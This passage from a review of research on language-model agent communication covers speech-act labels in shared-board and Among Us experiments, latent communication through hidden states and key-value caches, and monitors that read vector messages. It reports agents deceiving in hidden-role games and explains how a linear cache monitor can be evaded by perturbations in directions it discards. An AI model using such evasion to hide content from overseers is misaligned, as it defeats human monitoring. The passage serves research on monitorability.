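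Eichhorn and colleagues had Astra divide all 1,243 messages from the main comparison into 3,326 units and label each unit with one or more functions. Assertions made up 92 percent of Fable's units and 94 percent of Flash's, although Flash wrote only about 11 messages in total. Directives, which ask others to do something, made up 18 percent of Argon's units, 9 percent of Astra's and 8 percent of Sol's. In one run, an Argon agent wrote "please HOLD your queries", and the others waited for its results before choosing inputs that complemented them. No person checked the labels, and Astra labelled its own messages, though the transcripts didn't name the models.

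It would often be easy to check whether an agent's assertion is true here. The system records every agent's observations, so a program could verify a message such as "I have no queries left". It could also compare each posted observation with the function's true output, since the functions contain no random noise. Eichhorn and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

They also acknowledge that they recorded what agents posted and retrieved, but not whether agents used it. The higher scores suggest that Argon, Sol and Astra agents used some of it. A more direct test would be to alter a number in a posted observation before another agent reads it, and check whether that agent's predictions change. If they didn't, the agent might have ignored the message or noticed that the number conflicted with its own data.

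Another experiment had no board, but a shared folder contained a fictitious agent's request for data. The prompt didn't mention the folder. Sol and Astra agents wrote messages there in every run with four or eight observations per function. Luna agents never replied, although 149 of 150 came across the request. When the folder was empty, no agent tried to communicate.

### Speech acts in a game of hidden roles

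In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) found that directives were far more common in a text version of the game *Among Us*. Copies of the language model Llama 3.2 played 1,100 games in groups of four to eight. Most players were crew members, who moved between rooms to complete tasks. The others were impostors, who tried to kill crew members without being caught. When someone reported a body or called a meeting, the surviving players talked and then voted on whom to eject.

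Google's Gemini model sorted 34,882 utterances by *speech act*, the action a speaker performs by saying something. "Let's all check Electrical next" is a directive. "I saw Red in Storage right before the report" is a representative, which commits the speaker to the truth of a claim. About 98 percent of utterances were directives. Representatives made up 1.7 percent of impostors' utterances and 0.5 percent of crew members'.

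These figures are uncertain. Two people who labelled a sample of 50 utterances agreed on 72 percent of them. Milkowski and Weninger also ran Gemini three times on the full set, and only 40.9 percent of utterances got the same label every time. Each of the other utterances got at least one label other than directive, so directives made up at most about 80 percent of all labels across the three runs. The reported 98 percent could still be right for a single run or for a majority vote.

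The 98 percent is also not comparable with Argon's 18 percent. Gemini had to choose one label for each whole utterance, so "Red was in Electrical, let's vote Red out" would count as either a description or an instruction, although it is both, like the simple signals that Millikan describes. The players also spoke only in meetings that led to a vote, which gave them a reason to tell each other what to do.

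The labels describe what an utterance appears to do in the conversation. "I saw Red in Storage" is labelled a representative whether it's honest, mistaken or a lie. The game logs the players' actions, so a program could check many claims about who was where. Milkowski and Weninger also used Gemini to classify deception, and found that 91.2 percent of deceptive utterances were vague and only 2.2 percent were outright falsehoods. They don't report comparing the players' claims with the log.

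The labels also don't show that any agent acted on what it heard. The number of discussions and the length of utterances had little or no relation to whether the crew won. Crews won more often in games with a larger share of directives, but this correlation doesn't show that the directives helped. One could test whether a statement affects the vote by changing "Red" to "Blue" in that statement alone and comparing the votes.

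Similarly, one could place listeners in different rooms before they hear "Let's all check Electrical next". If they understand the words in the ordinary way, they should take different routes to the same room. A language model seems likely to do this, but the published work on these games includes neither experiment.

### Passing vectors instead of words

A language model turns each word, or part of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Each layer transforms these lists, and the results are called *hidden states*. From the last hidden state, the model calculates a probability for every possible next word and picks one. The message contains only the chosen words, so the receiver gets no information about the alternatives. The model also stores two lists, a key and a value, for each earlier word at every layer. This *key-value cache* lets it refer back to earlier text without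 processing it again.

*Beyond tokens* (2026) uses the term *latent communication* for systems in which the receiver takes in the sender's embeddings, hidden states or cache directly, without a conversion into words. In a system by Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), described in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, the sender writes a plan for a simulated household task, but the receiver gets the hidden states behind the words. The receiver's input is

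E = [e(x₁), …, e(xᵢ), h₁, …, h_L, e(xⱼ)],

where e(x) is the embedding of a word, h₁ to h_L are the sender's hidden states, and xᵢ and xⱼ mark the beginning and end of the message. A small trained network adapts the hidden states to the receiver.

On familiar kinds of task, the receiver succeeded 70.5 percent of the time with hidden states, 64.3 percent with the written plan and 62.1 percent with no message. With hidden states from a different task, it succeeded 61.4 percent of the time. Du and colleagues take the drop from 70.5 percent as evidence that the receiver uses the content. But training explicitly rewarded the receiver for reacting differently to matching and mismatched messages, so some sensitivity to the swap was to be expected. They also don't report a test in which an object moves after the sender has made its plan. Such a test could show whether the receiver treats the message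 as a location or a series of actions.

*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) tested systems in which one agent passes a key-value cache to another. The sender was given a list of four invented names, each paired with a random seven-letter word. The receiver couldn't see the list, but had to say which name went with a particular word. One model answered all 1,500 questions correctly with the right cache, but was correct 24 percent of the time, about the same as guessing, when the cache came from a list without the information needed to answer the question.

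When the receiver was given a cache from another example, its accuracy fell to 11 percent. About 64 percent of its answers were the right letter for the other example's question, so it was clearly following the cache. But the other example's list almost certainly didn't contain the word the receiver had been asked about. The receiver may have answered the other example's question, or taken an answer such as "B" from the cache.

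A similar ambiguity between describing and instructing arises here. As Cheng and colleagues define it, the cache depends on both the question and the list, so it could contain the facts or just the answer to give. One could distinguish these possibilities by keeping the cache and asking the receiver about a different word from the same list. If it answered correctly, the cache must have conveyed more than one answer.

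On standard tests, where the receiver could often find the answer by itself, which example's cache it received mattered much less. In Cheng and colleagues' main tests, accuracy with the right cache and with another example's cache differed by at most 2.8 points. On a set of medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but using another example's cache lowered it by only 0.4. Testing only with zeros would have greatly exaggerated the importance of the cache's contents. Two other published systems also did worse on the test with private facts. One conveyed only part of the information, and the other conveyed none that the researchers could detect.

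### Trying to read the vectors

Replacing a message can show that its content matters, but not what that content is. In *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a small network to answer questions about a cache that one agent passes to another. The sender knows some private facts and also publishes a statement in words. The network receives a compressed version of the cache, a question and a list of possible answers, and assigns a probability to each answer.

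To compare the cache with the public statement, the researchers derive a set of questions and expected answers from the statement. They then calculate

Γ(m, c) = (1/k) Σ log p(aᵢ | f(m), qᵢ),

where m is the cache, f(m) is its compressed version, c is the statement, k is the number of questions, and aᵢ is the answer to question qᵢ that the statement implies. If Γ is low, the cache and the statement probably disagree, and the system raises an alarm.

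Wang and colleagues generated the facts themselves, so they could check the readings. The network read 99.5 percent of the facts correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They also replaced some caches with ones from situations that differed in a single fact. The alarm flagged 93.1 percent of these replacements and 5.1 percent of unaltered messages.

This is good evidence that the cache contained the facts, but weaker evidence about what the receiver did with them. Changing a private fact moved the probability of the corresponding answer by only 13.8 points. The method also needs a list of questions and possible answers, and Wang and colleagues tested it only on artificial data.

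Someone who knows how the reading network works can also evade it. The compression f is linear and discards many directions in which a cache can vary. If a change δ lies only in those directions, then f(m + δ) = f(m), and the reading stays the same. The researchers also searched for small changes that would affect the receiver and still pass the check. About 70 percent of the time, a change of at most 1 percent of the cache's size made the receiver favour a chosen wrong answer and passed the check.

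A free description in English wouldn't require a list of questions, but it could be fluent and wrong. Denamganaï (2026) examines this problem in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. In these systems, one network describes a language model's hidden state in English, and another tries to rebuild the state from the description. This is a reconstruction game with English as the channel. The hidden states aren't messages between agents, but the same risk should apply to messages.

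Denamganaï proves that accurate reconstruction can't guarantee a correct description, because the network that reconstructs a hidden state from its description could undo the mistakes of the network that wrote it, just as translating back from English can undo a mistranslation. Denamganaï therefore tested whether a language model could use the descriptions to pick a true account of a conversation over similar false ones, for example with "trademark" changed to "copyright". Scores were scaled so that shuffled descriptions would get 0 percent and perfect choices 100 percent. The language model scored 12 percent with descriptions of one model's hidden states and about 25 percent with descriptions of another's, compared with 92 to 100 percent when it was given the conversation itself. The descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation a hidden state came from, so they usually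 had the right topic but unreliable details.

*StateBridge* (2026) brings vector messages closer to words by aligning the sender's hidden states with the embeddings of the words it wrote, though the words themselves aren't sent. A person might be able to read such a message by looking up the nearest word to each vector, but the receiver could be relying on the small differences between the vectors and those words' embeddings. One could test this by replacing each vector with its nearest word's embedding and checking whether the receiver behaves the same.

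### Which earlier tests carry over

Tests that change a message or the world work for any kind of message, because they don't require the researcher to read it. Measures that count symbols are harder to apply:

| Test | Written messages | Internal vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the message with one from another case | Possible, but not reported in the two studies above | Cheng and colleagues, Zhang and Emu, Gazzaev and colleagues |
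| Change a fact the sender knows and let it send a new message | Possible, but not reported in the two studies above | Gazzaev and colleagues |
| Change the world after the sender has chosen its message | Possible, but not reported in the two studies above | Possible, but not reported in the studies above |
| Predict a chosen fact from the message | Possible | Wang and colleagues |
| Count how often each message goes with each state | Unreliable, because messages rarely repeat | Unreliable, for the same reason |
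| Check whether each symbol has one meaning | Requires a list of properties and allowance for context | There are no discrete symbols to check |

When Gazzaev and colleagues changed an entry in the sender's table of codes, the receiver switched to the new code every time.

Estimating mutual information by counting messages fails because long messages are almost always unique, which inflates the estimate. Zhang and Emu instead test whether a classifier can predict one property, such as whether the sender's own answer is correct, from messages it hasn't seen. This gives a lower limit on how much information the messages carry about that property, but doesn't show what else they contain.

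Topographic similarity needs only distances between messages, so in principle it can be computed for vectors and for whole sentences. But as with untrained agents, a high score may only reflect how the network represents its input.

Positive listening and causal influence also apply to language-model agents, since Zhang and Emu could measure both by removing or replacing messages. They also compared the sender's message with one that the receiver generated for itself. On the easier arithmetic problems described earlier, the receiver did better with the sender's message than with one about another problem, but 2 points worse than with its own, a difference that could be due to chance. A message's content can therefore be useful even if the receiver could have worked it out alone.

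Researchers could test whether written messages keep their public meaning by paraphrasing them or giving them to a person or a different model. If the new reader does much worse than the original partner, the agents may be relying on something other than the words' ordinary meanings. Eichhorn and colleagues used only copies of the same model in each group, so their results don't answer this question. When the messages are vectors, even a different model needs training before it can use them. Du and colleagues trained a Llama model on hidden states from a Qwen model, and it succeeded in 71 percent of household tasks, about as often as with hidden states from a model in its own family.
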